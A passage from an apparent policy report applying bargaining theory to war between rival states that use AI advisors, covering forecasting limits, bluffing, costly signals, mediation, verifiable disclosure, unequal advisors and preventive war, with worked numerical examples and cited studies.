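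Chance also limits how well advisors can predict a war, because the outcome may depend on small events such as a storm or a misread order. The rivals can still reach a deal if both advisors give the same odds. But chance makes disagreements between the advisors harder to resolve, because even how a war ends reveals little about whether a forecast was good.

### Forecasting a war that nobody has fought

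Developers can test a forecasting system by asking it about events after its training data ends. Shulman gave the example of asking a model trained on text up to 2021 what happened in 2022 and 2023. Developers could also let the model search for information and write code, then reward it for accuracy. At the time of the interview, he said, early papers had tried this with older language models and the results were not yet very good. Those models are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current systems.

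The more lasting difficulty Shulman raised is a shortage of independent examples. A developer could ask a system to predict what will happen to each of a million workers next year and get a million largely independent answers. But there is only one history of the world economy or of relations between great powers. If a system learns during training that there was a recession in 2008, this also affects its answers about unemployment and health in the years around it, so it may seem to have predicted things it had partly been told.

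A good record on short-term questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last until March, would still be useful evidence that a system weighs news sensibly and is not overconfident. These questions have many precedents and get a clear answer within months. Even so, they may be hard in the cases that matter most. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if uncertainty between states causes wars, outside researchers can't tell which crises will end in war unless they are better informed than the states. A system that works from public information faces the same obstacle.

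The outcome of a war is even harder to learn about from experience. Probability forecasts are often judged by their Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. If A's true chance of winning is 0.55, as in the table, a forecaster who always said 0.55 would average 0.2475 over many wars, while one who always said 0.7 would average 0.27. This difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that it would take roughly 175 independent wars of the same kind to show clearly which forecaster was better. After a single war, the forecaster who said 0.7 would score better 55 per cent of the time.

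Forecasters can also agree and be wrong. Debs recalls that in February 2022 most analysts expected a quick Russian victory in Ukraine. By one widely used measure, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. The attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later. These analysts had similar evidence and reached similar conclusions, as Shulman expects AI systems to do.

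Shared error is less likely to cause a war than disagreement is. It moves the bargaining range without narrowing it, so neither government sees a reason to fight rather than settle. The greater danger is that the advisors have too little evidence to reach agreement. If two powers had new weapons and no recent experience of fighting each other, estimates of who would win would rest largely on war games and on assumptions about how soldiers and machines would perform. Advisors trained on the same public record might share those assumptions. If each learned from its own side's secret exercises, their estimates of one side's probability of winning could easily differ by 0.3, and there would be too few past wars to show which advisor was right.

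## Would loyal advisors help their principals bluff?

An aligned advisor should recommend bluffing whenever it would get its principal better terms. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting. B would now lose either 5 or 30 by fighting, with equal odds, and only B knows which. War is worth 35 to B in the first case and 10 in the second. A makes one demand, and if B refuses it, they fight.

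If A demands 65, B accepts whatever its costs. If A demands 90, a high-cost B accepts, but a low-cost B fights a war that is worth 50 to A. The larger demand brings A an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, so a perfectly rational advisor recommends it, even though it leads to war half the time. The advisor would still recommend it as long as A thought the chance of a high-cost B was above 0.375, the point at which the two demands are worth the same.

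A high-cost B would keep 25 more if it could pass for a low-cost one, because A would then make the smaller demand. Its advisor therefore has good reason to help it bluff, for instance by drafting defiant speeches and hiding signs that the public is tired of war. A still can't learn B's costs by asking, and more eloquent advisors don't change this, because a bluffing B has one too. Only a low-cost B ends up at war, because A doesn't believe it when it tells the truth.

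An early experiment with AI negotiators fits this pattern. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues of bargaining in which each side had private information. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model trained to imitate people. The systems were primitive by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would risk losing a deal.

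### Signals that a bluffer would not copy

A can learn something from B's actions if a bluffer would lose too much by taking them. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it can't recover, for example by keeping an army on the border for months. It ties its hands when it makes backing down damaging to itself, for example by staking its leader's reputation on a public vow.

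In the example so far, a low-cost B gains nothing from being believed. If A knew B's costs were 5, it would demand 65 and leave B with 35, which is what B expects from war. Suppose instead that once A feels sure of B's costs, the two sides share equally what they save by avoiding war. A low-cost B then gets 42.5 and a high-cost B gets 30. If A mistakes a low-cost B for a high-cost one, it demands 70, and B goes to war, expecting 35. Being taken for a low-cost state is therefore worth 7.5 to a low-cost B and 12.5 to a high-cost B that bluffs.

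Sinking costs can't work if the signal is equally expensive for both kinds of B, because it would have to cost more than 12.5 to stop a bluffer and a low-cost B would pay at most 7.5. But the model measures costs relative to the stakes. Suppose both kinds would lose the same lives and money in a war, and the low-cost B has lower relative costs because it values the prize six times as much. Any other expense then also weighs one-sixth as much on it. A deployment that costs a high-cost B 13 costs a low-cost B only about 2, so only the low-cost B will pay for it. B's advisor could work out the cheapest deployment that would convince A, and A's advisor could confirm that a bluffer would not have paid for it.

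Suppose B publicly vows never to accept A's demand of 70, so that its leaders would now rather fight than give in. If A were certain to yield, every B would make this vow, so it would reveal nothing about B's costs. But A may be unable to yield, perhaps because it has made a vow of its own. A high-cost B gets 30 if it concedes. If it makes the vow, it gets 42.5 when A yields and a war worth 10 when A does not. The vow therefore leaves it worse off on average once the chance that A stands firm exceeds 12.5 ÷ 32.5, or about 0.38. A low-cost B would have fought anyway, so it loses nothing by making the vow. A can therefore tell the two apart only when the vow carries a substantial risk of war.

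Advisors that made threats more believable might not make war rarer. Clifton warns that small improvements in credibility could make conflict worse, even if perfect credibility would remove some of its causes. Governments might commit to carrying out threats more often, and the total harm could grow.

### When can a negotiation guarantee peace?

Perhaps the problem is the way A and B bargain, and their advisors could design a better procedure than a single demand. Fey and Ramsay studied every possible procedure at once by using a theorem called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any negotiation, a simple scheme can produce the same outcomes. In this scheme, each side reports its secret, a fixed rule turns the two reports into a settlement or a war, and neither side gains by lying. If no scheme of this kind always brings peace, then no negotiation does, however many offers the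 AI advisors exchange.

When the only secret is the cost of war, rivals can avoid fighting by splitting the prize according to the odds of victory, whatever either side claims. Giving 60 to A and 40 to B leaves both better off than fighting, whether B's costs are 5 or 30. Any fixed split that gives A between 50 and 65 would work here.

The rule can't depend on B's costs, however. If peace were certain, bluffing would carry no risk of war, so a B due worse terms would imitate one due better terms. Fey and Ramsay prove that a procedure that always keeps the peace must give a state the same terms on average whatever its resolve, so a more resolved state can do better than a less resolved one only if there is some chance of war.

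In the example, A can guarantee peace at any time by demanding 65. Its advisor recommends 90 because that brings in 5 more on average. For the same reason, it would advise against a fixed 60 to 40 rule, which B's advisor would welcome. War is possible here because A can make a final demand and its advisor uses that power loyally. Fey and Ramsay describe a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which B can also make offers and either side can go to war in any round. That model has an equilibrium without war, in which both kinds of B accept the first offer or both make the same counteroffer, which A accepts.

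Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. No procedure could guarantee peace in the earlier example, where A might have a secret weapon and B might have secret defences. Fey and Ramsay show that such a procedure exists when war is costly enough, but A might still not choose it.

Suppose B knows A's exact chance of winning, while A knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. War costs A 10 and B 15. B expects at most 60 − 15 = 45 from war, so a fixed split that gives A 55 would always keep the peace. But if A can make a final demand, it does best by asking for 70, which leads to war with probability 0.375. In this game, which Fey and Ramsay take from work by Reed, A stops risking war only when the joint costs of war reach 40. When the joint costs are between 20 and 40, a peaceful procedure is available, but A's loyal advisor recommends against it.

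### Proof instead of talk

All these results assume that B can make claims but can't prove them. If B could prove its costs, for example by opening its accounts to inspectors, bluffing might stop working even if no one confessed. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose B's costs could be 5, 15 or 30, and the two sides again share the savings equally once A knows B's costs. B would then get 42.5, 37.5 or 30. If every B kept quiet, A would treat them all as roughly average, so a B with costs of 5 would gain by opening its accounts. A would then conclude that any B that stayed silent had costs of 15 or 30, so a B with costs of 15 would open its accounts too, to avoid being mistaken for the weaker one. Only a B with costs of 30 would stay silent, so its advisor could avoid lying but couldn't hide those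 costs from A.

Unravelling depends on B gaining something by providing proof. If A had the power to make a final demand, it would use the proof to push B down to what B expects from war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies informed parties in this position, who would rather not reveal what they know. In some equilibria, being able to show hard evidence leaves a party worse off. If a government is able to open its accounts, its rival can treat a refusal to do so as an admission.

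Doubts about whether B can prove its costs also weaken the argument. Suppose again that costs are 5 or 30, but that half of all low-cost states cannot prove that their costs are low. One in three silent Bs is then a low-cost state. Demanding 70 from every silent B brings A an average of 63.3, which is more than the 57.5 it could safely demand. The overall chance of war is one in four, compared with one in two if no proof were possible, so even unreliable means of proof help.

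Unravelling can also fail because the proof exposes a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country whose army may be strong or weak and which also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would find the weak point as well. In the earlier example, a strong B would concede 55 and a weak B 75. Suppose that if A attacked the weak point, A would gain 8 and B would lose 20, but if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 12. Without an inspection, A expects to lose 2 by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack. A strong B that let the inspectors in would end up with 45 − 20 = 25, less than the 45 it can get by fighting.

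A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and A can't tell it from a weak one. If A thinks B is probably weak, it demands 75, and a strong B goes to war. An inspection that revealed only the army's strength would solve the problem, but Clifton notes that limiting what an inspection reveals may be difficult.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B reveal everything, but only if A has already bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to accept 55 if B turns out to be strong. In their model, each side hands its decisions to a computer program that can read the other side's program. A program reveals its side's secrets and carries out the agreed settlement only if the other program will do the same. Otherwise it keeps the secrets and punishes the other side.

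They prove that such programs can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure while the other was punishing it. This includes outcomes with no war. The theorem does not contradict Fey and Ramsay's, because it lets each side prove what it knows and bind itself not to back out after learning the other's secret, and Fey and Ramsay rule out both.

The two programs could keep simulating each other without ever deciding whether to cooperate. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton give each program a small chance of cooperating without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and responds to the result. The chain of simulations therefore ends eventually, but a cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is ε, a cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or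 about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent.

The practical difficulties are larger. Each side must show that the program it has revealed is the one that will make its decisions, and a rival that reads the program may find the secrets in it. One proposed remedy is a sealed computer in which copies of the two AIs examine each other. The computer erases its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side has not agreed to release. Programs built separately by different developers may also be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their scheme as an ideal standard, and wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

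### An advisor that will not lie

A government might get some of the benefit of proof from an advisor that may decline to answer but never lies, even to a rival. If A can confirm that B's advisor follows this rule, A can trust its answers as much as an inspection. When B's costs are low, the advisor will say that they are 5, so A will take silence as an admission that they are high. To protect a high-cost B, the advisor would have to refuse the question in every case, including those where the truth would help B.

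Whether a state would want an honest advisor depends on its reputation. Suppose again that the two sides share the savings equally once A knows B's costs. If A thinks high and low costs are equally likely, it demands 70 when it doesn't know B's costs. A low-cost B then fights, which is worth 35 to it, and a high-cost B accepts 30. An honest advisor would raise the low-cost B's payoff to 42.5 and leave the high-cost B's at 30, so B should want one.

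If A thought there was only a one-in-five chance that B's costs were high, it would demand a safe 57.5 from every B. A high-cost B could then get 42.5 because of its reputation for low costs, and an honest advisor would reduce that by 12.5. A low-cost B would get 42.5 with or without an honest advisor. States that others consider weak therefore have the most to gain from advisors that can't lie, while states with a reputation for toughness have reason to keep the option of bluffing. The choice of advisor may also become a signal. If governments choose after learning their own costs, a rival may wonder why one of them turned down the honest advisor.

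An advisor that sometimes admits weakness can also help its principal, even when A can make a final demand. In the opening example, A demands 90 and war follows half the time. Suppose B's advisor follows a fixed, public rule. When B's costs are low, it declines to comment. When they are high, it admits this 40 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to comment. A then hears "no comment" 80 per cent of the time, and in those cases there is a 37.5 per cent chance that B's costs are high. At that probability, demanding 90 and making the safe demand of 65 are worth the same to A. If the advisor admitted weakness slightly more often, A would prefer the safe demand after hearing "no comment".

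A then demands 90 after an admission and 65 after silence, B accepts either demand, and there is no war. A still averages 70. B's average rises from 22.5 to 30, because B gets the 7.5 that war used to destroy on average.

The difficulty comes when B's costs are high and the rule calls for an admission, because B then gets 10 but could get 35 if its advisor kept quiet. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) compares a sender that can commit in advance to a rule about what to reveal with one that decides after learning the facts. The sender that decides later never does better, and does as well only under certain conditions. B would therefore have to give up the power to overrule its advisor. The rule serves B's interests when B adopts it, but following it in a crisis may look like betrayal.

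B could also withhold information from its honest advisor or give it false figures, which the advisor would then repeat in good faith. A would have to check what the advisor had been told as well as whether it lies, so trust between them would depend on how well each side can inspect the other's systems.

### A mediator that hears both sides' secrets

Rivals that won't reveal their weaknesses to each other might reveal them to a neutral third party. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study a mediator that has no information of its own and cannot enforce anything. It hears each side in private, then proposes a settlement that either side can reject.

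A version of their model that other researchers later used in a laboratory gives convenient numbers. Each side is strong or weak with equal odds, and only it knows which. War shrinks the prize from 100 to 70. Two equally matched sides get 35 each from a war, and a strong side takes all 70 from a weak one. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from war, so it refuses an equal split. The mediator that best preserves peace follows this programme:

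| What the two sides tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side with probability 5/8, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, and otherwise walks out, which leads to war |

When the mediator proposes a 50–50 split, a strong side can't be sure whether its opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has told the truth, the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so war is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and the strong side is just willing to accept. A weak side that claims to be strong sometimes gets 70 but risks a war in which it gets nothing. Lying and honesty both bring it 43.75 on average, so it has no reason to lie. War breaks out only when both sides are strong and the mediator walks out, which happens one time in eight.

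If the two sides spoke directly, a strong side that heard its opponent admit weakness would always insist on 70. Weak sides would then have more to gain by lying, and only a greater risk of war could keep them honest. In the best version of direct talks where both sides tell the truth, two sides that both claimed to be strong would have to fight four times in five, and the overall chance of war would be one in five.

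Hörner and colleagues show that, throughout their model, the mediator is as good at preventing war as an arbitrator that could force both sides to obey. When a strong side faced a weak one, the arbitrator would give the strong side 62.5 and the weak side 37.5. The mediator can't make a strong side accept 62.5 from an opponent that it knows to be weak, but its mixture of 70 and 50 also averages 62.5.

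The mediator has to keep each side's secrets and be willing to walk out even when a settlement is still possible. Human mediators may find it hard to abandon talks that could still save lives. An AI running a published programme might do so more reliably, if both sides could confirm that it was running that programme and that neither side could see what the other had told it.

This kind of mediation helps with secrets about strength. But Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found mediation had no advantage over direct talks when the secret was the cost of war. A mediator would therefore not solve the problem in the opening example, because a high-cost B would tell the mediator that its costs were 5.

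Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model on 144 people, most of them undergraduates in New York. Each took part in 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 rounds with a computer mediator, whose programme was always displayed on a screen for everyone to see. When strong and weak players were equally common, weak players admitted their weakness 31 per cent of the time in direct talks and 57 per cent with the mediator. When only a third of the players were strong, the figures were 30 and 64 per cent. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator than without it.

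One reason is that a strong player is only just willing to accept an equal split. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, a strong player offered 50 is more likely to be facing a weak opponent than the programme was designed for, and should choose war. A more cautious mediator could leave some margin by proposing 50–50 to unequal pairs a quarter of the time instead of three-eighths, and walking out 60 per cent of the time when both sides claimed to be strong. War would then be worth about 48.5 to a strong player offered 50, and the chance of war would rise only from 12.5 to 15 per cent.

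But this fragility can't be the whole explanation, because when a third of the players were strong, the best programme did not conceal the opponent's strength, and mediation still brought no more peace. Casella and colleagues found that players were not choosing at random. Two-thirds of the weak players lost no more than 5 per cent by departing from their best strategy, but these small departures together caused a good deal of conflict. AI advisors would probably make fewer of them. However, the same programme also has several equilibria, some with more lying and war than others. An advisor that expects the other side to lie may be right to recommend lying too, so even two very capable advisors could settle into one of the worse equilibria.

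## What happens when one side's advisor is better?

So far, this report has assumed that the two advisors are about equally good. If A's advisor is better than B's, it could raise A's chance of winning a war by planning better campaigns. It could also estimate the odds of victory more accurately, negotiate a larger share for A of what both sides save by not fighting, or tell when B is bluffing. All four advantages can improve A's terms, but they affect the risk of war differently.

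### A lead that only one side knows about

In the running example, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and both sides would rather accept any settlement that gives A between 50 and 75 than fight. Suppose A's new advisor finds a way to raise A's chance to 0.9. War is then worth 80 to A and −5 to B, so B would rather give up the whole prize than fight. If both governments know this, they can settle on any share for A between 80 and 100. B does much worse than before, but it has no more reason to go to war than it did.

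If B doesn't know about the improvement, B still puts A's chance of winning at 0.6 and offers at most 75. A won't take less than 80, so they fight. If the secret improvement added less than 0.25 to A's chance of winning, there would still be settlements that both sides would accept.

B might suspect that A has an advantage and still risk a fight. Suppose they are dividing 100 and B makes a single offer. A would accept 50 without the advantage but would need 80 with it. If B offers 80, A will accept either way, but B keeps only 20. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 if A accepts and ends up with −5 if they fight. Offering 50 is better for B on average unless it thinks the chance that A has the advantage is above about 55 per cent.

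A could try to avoid the war by proving its advantage. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, notes that in most models of private information, weak states bluff and strong states end up fighting. The strong states would always reveal their strength if they could. But revealing an advantage that comes from a better advisor may destroy it. If the advisor has found a flaw in B's air defences, showing B the plan to exploit it lets B repair the flaw. If the advantage comes from a new way of training or using the advisor, B may copy it.

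Suppose B could use what it learned to bring A's chance of winning back down to 0.6. A would then get at most 75 by revealing its advantage, but it expects 80 from war, so a loyal advisor recommends keeping the secret and fighting. Even if A could get the most B would concede, revealing the advantage would leave A better off only if its chance stayed above 0.65 after B responded. If the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, A's chance would have to stay above 0.775.

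A might instead demonstrate its advisor's general ability, for example by having it beat B's advisor in war games between imaginary countries. That would keep the real plan secret, but B would still have to guess how much the difference in ability would matter in an actual war, and it might suspect A of choosing games that suited A's advisor.

### When only one side's estimates improve

More accurate forecasts on one side can prevent a war or cause one. In the earlier example, lowering A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.6 was enough to make a deal possible. But suppose both sides think A's chance is 0.6 when it is really 0.9. They can settle as long as they share this mistake. If only A's advisor discovers the truth, A will demand at least 80, and B, still believing the chance is 0.6, will refuse.

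A better advisor can also help its principal work out what victory would be worth. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which two sides keep escalating until one gives in or a disaster strikes both. Each side has only an estimate of its own gain from winning. A better estimate makes a side give in sooner if it learns that winning is worth little to it, and later if winning is worth a lot. The crisis ends as soon as either side gives in, so the earlier concessions matter more. In one example, where winning adds anything from zero to ten times the value of getting out safely, the chance of avoiding disaster is 29 per cent when neither side knows its own gain and 53 per cent when each knows its own gain exactly.

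If the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement to one side's advisor also raises the chance of peace, by half as much as the same improvement to both. If they start out unequal, it can lower that chance. Sorokin and Winter describe a case in which one side knows exactly what it would gain and the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed side usually gives in almost at once, so disaster is very unlikely. A slightly better advisor would make that side hold out longer and lower the chance of peace. The model fits a standoff better than a negotiation, because the two sides can't offer to divide the prize and neither can infer anything about its rival's gains from learning more about its own.

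### Harder bargaining and better bluff detection

If both sides know the odds, a better negotiator might get A 70 instead of 60. B would still settle, because the 30 it keeps is more than the 25 it expects from war. Harder bargaining risks war when A doesn't know how much B will concede. In the earlier example where B's costs were either 5 or 30, a fixed split of 60 to 40 always kept the peace, but a final demand of 90 led to war half the time. An advisor that makes A better at issuing final demands could therefore get A more on average but also cause more wars.

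An advisor that could always tell a high-cost B from a low-cost one would remove that risk. A would demand 90 from a high-cost B and 65 from a low-cost B, and both would accept. A's average would rise from 70 to 77.5, while B's would stay at 22.5.

A less reliable bluff detector can instead make war more likely. Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B's costs are high. Without further information, A makes the safe demand of 65 and there is no war. Now A gets an advisor that identifies B's costs correctly 80 per cent of the time. When the advisor reports high costs, the chance that it is right is about 63 per cent, which is high enough to make demanding 90 worthwhile. A loyal advisor would still recommend acting on its reading, because A's average rises from 65 to 68.9, even though the chance of war rises from zero to 14 per cent.

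B would also try to make itself harder to predict, just as a weak state has reason to hide from better forecasters. Some evidence still suggests that better observation prevents war. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post, reports that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many casualties. This evidence is weak, because states that own satellites probably differ from others in many other ways. The post's author also came to doubt that better prediction would leave states with fewer secrets.

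### How an informed advisor can hurt its own side

When A knows that B has a well-informed advisor, A may change its plans in a way that leaves B worse off than if B had no advisor. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen, using small games in which an AI knows a fact that matters to both players.

One of their games shows the value of exclusive advice. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal odds, and each player chooses one place to search. If only one player chooses correctly, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, both average 1/2. If the AI tells only one player where the treasure is, that player always chooses correctly and the other does so half the time, so the advised player averages 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. If the AI tells both, they both go to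 the treasure and get 1/2 each, the same as their average without advice. Because the payoffs always add up to 1, advice in this game can only move value from one player to the other.

In another game, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| | Strong defender | Weak defender |
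|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, its best choice is a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the defender has a loyal AI that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly, the AI will do so when the defender is strong, because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender is equally likely to be strong and get 3 or weak and get −10, an average of −3.5. It would have been better off without the AI, even though the AI does the best it can for the defender in each case. The same unravelling made it hard for a high-cost B to keep quiet.

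Private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In a third game, the defender can guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess. A wrong guess is so damaging that a defender without advice declines, and it gets a payoff of 3 when the attacker responds with its best move. If the attacker knows that an AI will tell the defender which situation it is in, the attacker switches to the move that works best against a correct guess, and the defender gets only 2. In both of these games, the defender would avoid the loss if its AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

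These proofs show that such games exist, but not how common they are. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the players meet only once, start with the same beliefs and trust the AI, which knows the relevant fact with certainty. The attacker also knows whether the AI is present, the AI can't commit to staying silent, and the players can't negotiate a settlement. Rival governments would break several of these assumptions. For example, a government that kept its advisor secret would avoid the change in its rival's behaviour, but it would have the kind of hidden advantage that can lead to war.

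### Experiments with unequal AI negotiators

Most experiments with stronger and weaker AI negotiators involve small commercial deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 company employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the advantage was roughly 12 or 13 per cent.

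The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading in a friendly market, so they may have been less suspicious than rivals would be.

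The advantage of a better agent also depends on whether it is buying or selling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over cars, electronics and houses in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Sellers with weak agents earned 9.5 per cent less on average than when both sides had strong ones, while buyers with weak agents paid only about 2 per cent more.

A model that is more capable in general is not always the better bargainer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from three companies. The more capable of two models from the same company usually got the larger share. But when the companies' best models faced each other, the one from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller. The division depended much more on how patient the experimenters told the agents to be than on which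 model was bargaining. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. An advisor that made this mistake for B might accept less than B could get by fighting. This would avoid a war at first, but B's government might refuse to honour the deal once it understood the terms.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their opponents valued. The agents understood this early and accurately but did not reliably use it to get more for themselves. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports more worrying results from bargaining between suppliers and purchasers. Better-informed suppliers got more of the gains, and in one setting with a moderate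 information gap, the two sides almost never reached a deal. The experiment had only a few runs per setting, so it is better evidence that such breakdowns can happen than of how often they do.

A principal can also waste good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from an AI that outperformed human traders. Groups made significantly larger total gains only when they could let the AI act for them. When it only advised, people often changed or ignored its suggestions, yet more of them preferred this arrangement. Players who weren't using the AI also gained 21.6 per cent more when others delegated to it, because it proposed trades that were good for both parties. A better agent on one side can therefore help the other side too, at least when some trades benefit everyone.

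None of these experiments let a side take the goods by force if talks failed, so they mainly measure how a better agent changes the terms. But the survey in Anthropic's experiment is also relevant to the risk of war. If B can lose repeatedly to a better advisor without noticing, it won't lower its estimate of its own chances, and a large gap between the advisors may stay hidden until a crisis.

### How large is the gap, and how much do months matter?

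Rankings of publicly available models are a poor guide to the gap between two governments' advisors. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers have at first given some of their most advanced models only to approved users, so a rival may be unable to test the best system. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on competition between the United States and China, Karl Mueller thinks outsiders will struggle to monitor progress towards AGI with any precision. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do.

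People often measure a technological gap by how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The same lag can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast advisors improve. Suppose the length of the tasks an advisor can complete doubles every year. A follower six months behind can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader's. If the length doubles every four months, the figure is about 35 per cent.

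Fast progress also makes information about a rival go out of date sooner. In the running example, a deal is possible as long as B underestimates A's chance of winning by no more than 0.25. If A's advisor secretly adds 0.02 to that chance each month, the two sides can still settle when B's estimate is a year old. If it adds 0.05 a month, an estimate more than five months old can lead to war.

A lead in AI may take years to become a lead on the battlefield. Mueller, in an essay in Kreps and colleagues, assumes that armed forces and governments will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. The delay could be shorter if the advantage comes from an advisor that finds a better way to use existing forces.

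Nuclear weapons limit the effect further. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI would give a state little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the state could not reliably destroy the rival's weapons or defend against them. In terms of the model, a nuclear war would be so destructive that both sides would prefer many settlements to war, even with a large hidden difference in conventional strength. Hidden gaps are therefore more dangerous between states without nuclear weapons, or in disputes where neither side expects the other to use them.

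### Sharing advisors or keeping them balanced

The leader could remove the gap by sharing its advisor. Mueller's essay lists technology-sharing agreements among the incentives that might persuade a rival not to attack. In the bargaining model, though, peace requires only that both sides know the odds, even if their strength is unequal. Sharing would therefore help mainly by showing B what A's advisor can do, since B would have the same one.

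A would lose a lot by sharing. If both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.9 and they agree on the middle of the bargaining range, A gets 90. If sharing brings the chance back to 0.6, A gets 62.5. A's loyal advisor would therefore oppose sharing unless B offered something valuable in return, or A feared that B would attack before falling further behind.

Sharing may also help an attacker as much as a defender. Mattsson and colleagues prove this for a broad class of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use the same advice to work out its own. Each new copy of a powerful advisor also gives individuals and small groups another chance to steal or misuse it. Fearon thinks AGI's greatest threat to physical security is that it could help such groups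 and individuals obtain weapons of mass destruction.

An advisor that tells both sides the same truths can still favour one of them. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender can guarantee itself a win if it knows the situation, and in the other two the attacker can. If the advisor reveals everything, each side wins half the time. If it reveals only the situations that help the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time on average. So if A supplied the shared advisor, B would have to check what it left out as well as whether its statements were true.

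The two sides could limit these drawbacks by sharing only a forecaster and keeping their military planners separate. A shared forecaster could use public evidence to correct mistakes without giving B a better plan of attack. But its forecasts would not account for an advantage that A kept secret, so it would still put A's chance at 0.6 when the true figure was 0.9.

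## Would a race for better AI give the side falling behind a reason to strike?

A gap between two advisors can cause a war even when both governments know about it. If B's AI is improving faster than A's, both may correctly expect B to be stronger in a few years. A may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon counted this kind of preventive war among commitment problems.

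Suppose A and B dispute an income of 100 in each of five periods. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B's better advisor will reduce that to 0.3 after the first period. The winner of a war gets all the remaining income, and the war costs A 10 and B 15, as before.

If A attacks at once, it expects 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 and B expects 0.4 × 500 − 15 = 185. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives A between 290 and 315 over the five periods. But B can hand over at most 100 in the first period, so A would have to receive at least 190 later. By then A's chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.3, so fighting over the remaining 400 is worth only 0.3 × 400 − 10 = 110 to A, and B has no reason to give A more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 110 = 210 to A, so A attacks. Even if A could get the most that a stronger B would concede, which is 135, its total would be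 only 235.

B loses by this too, since it would have kept up to 210 under the deal. A may even believe that B's present leaders mean to honour their promise, but they or their successors will do better by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even between states with complete information.

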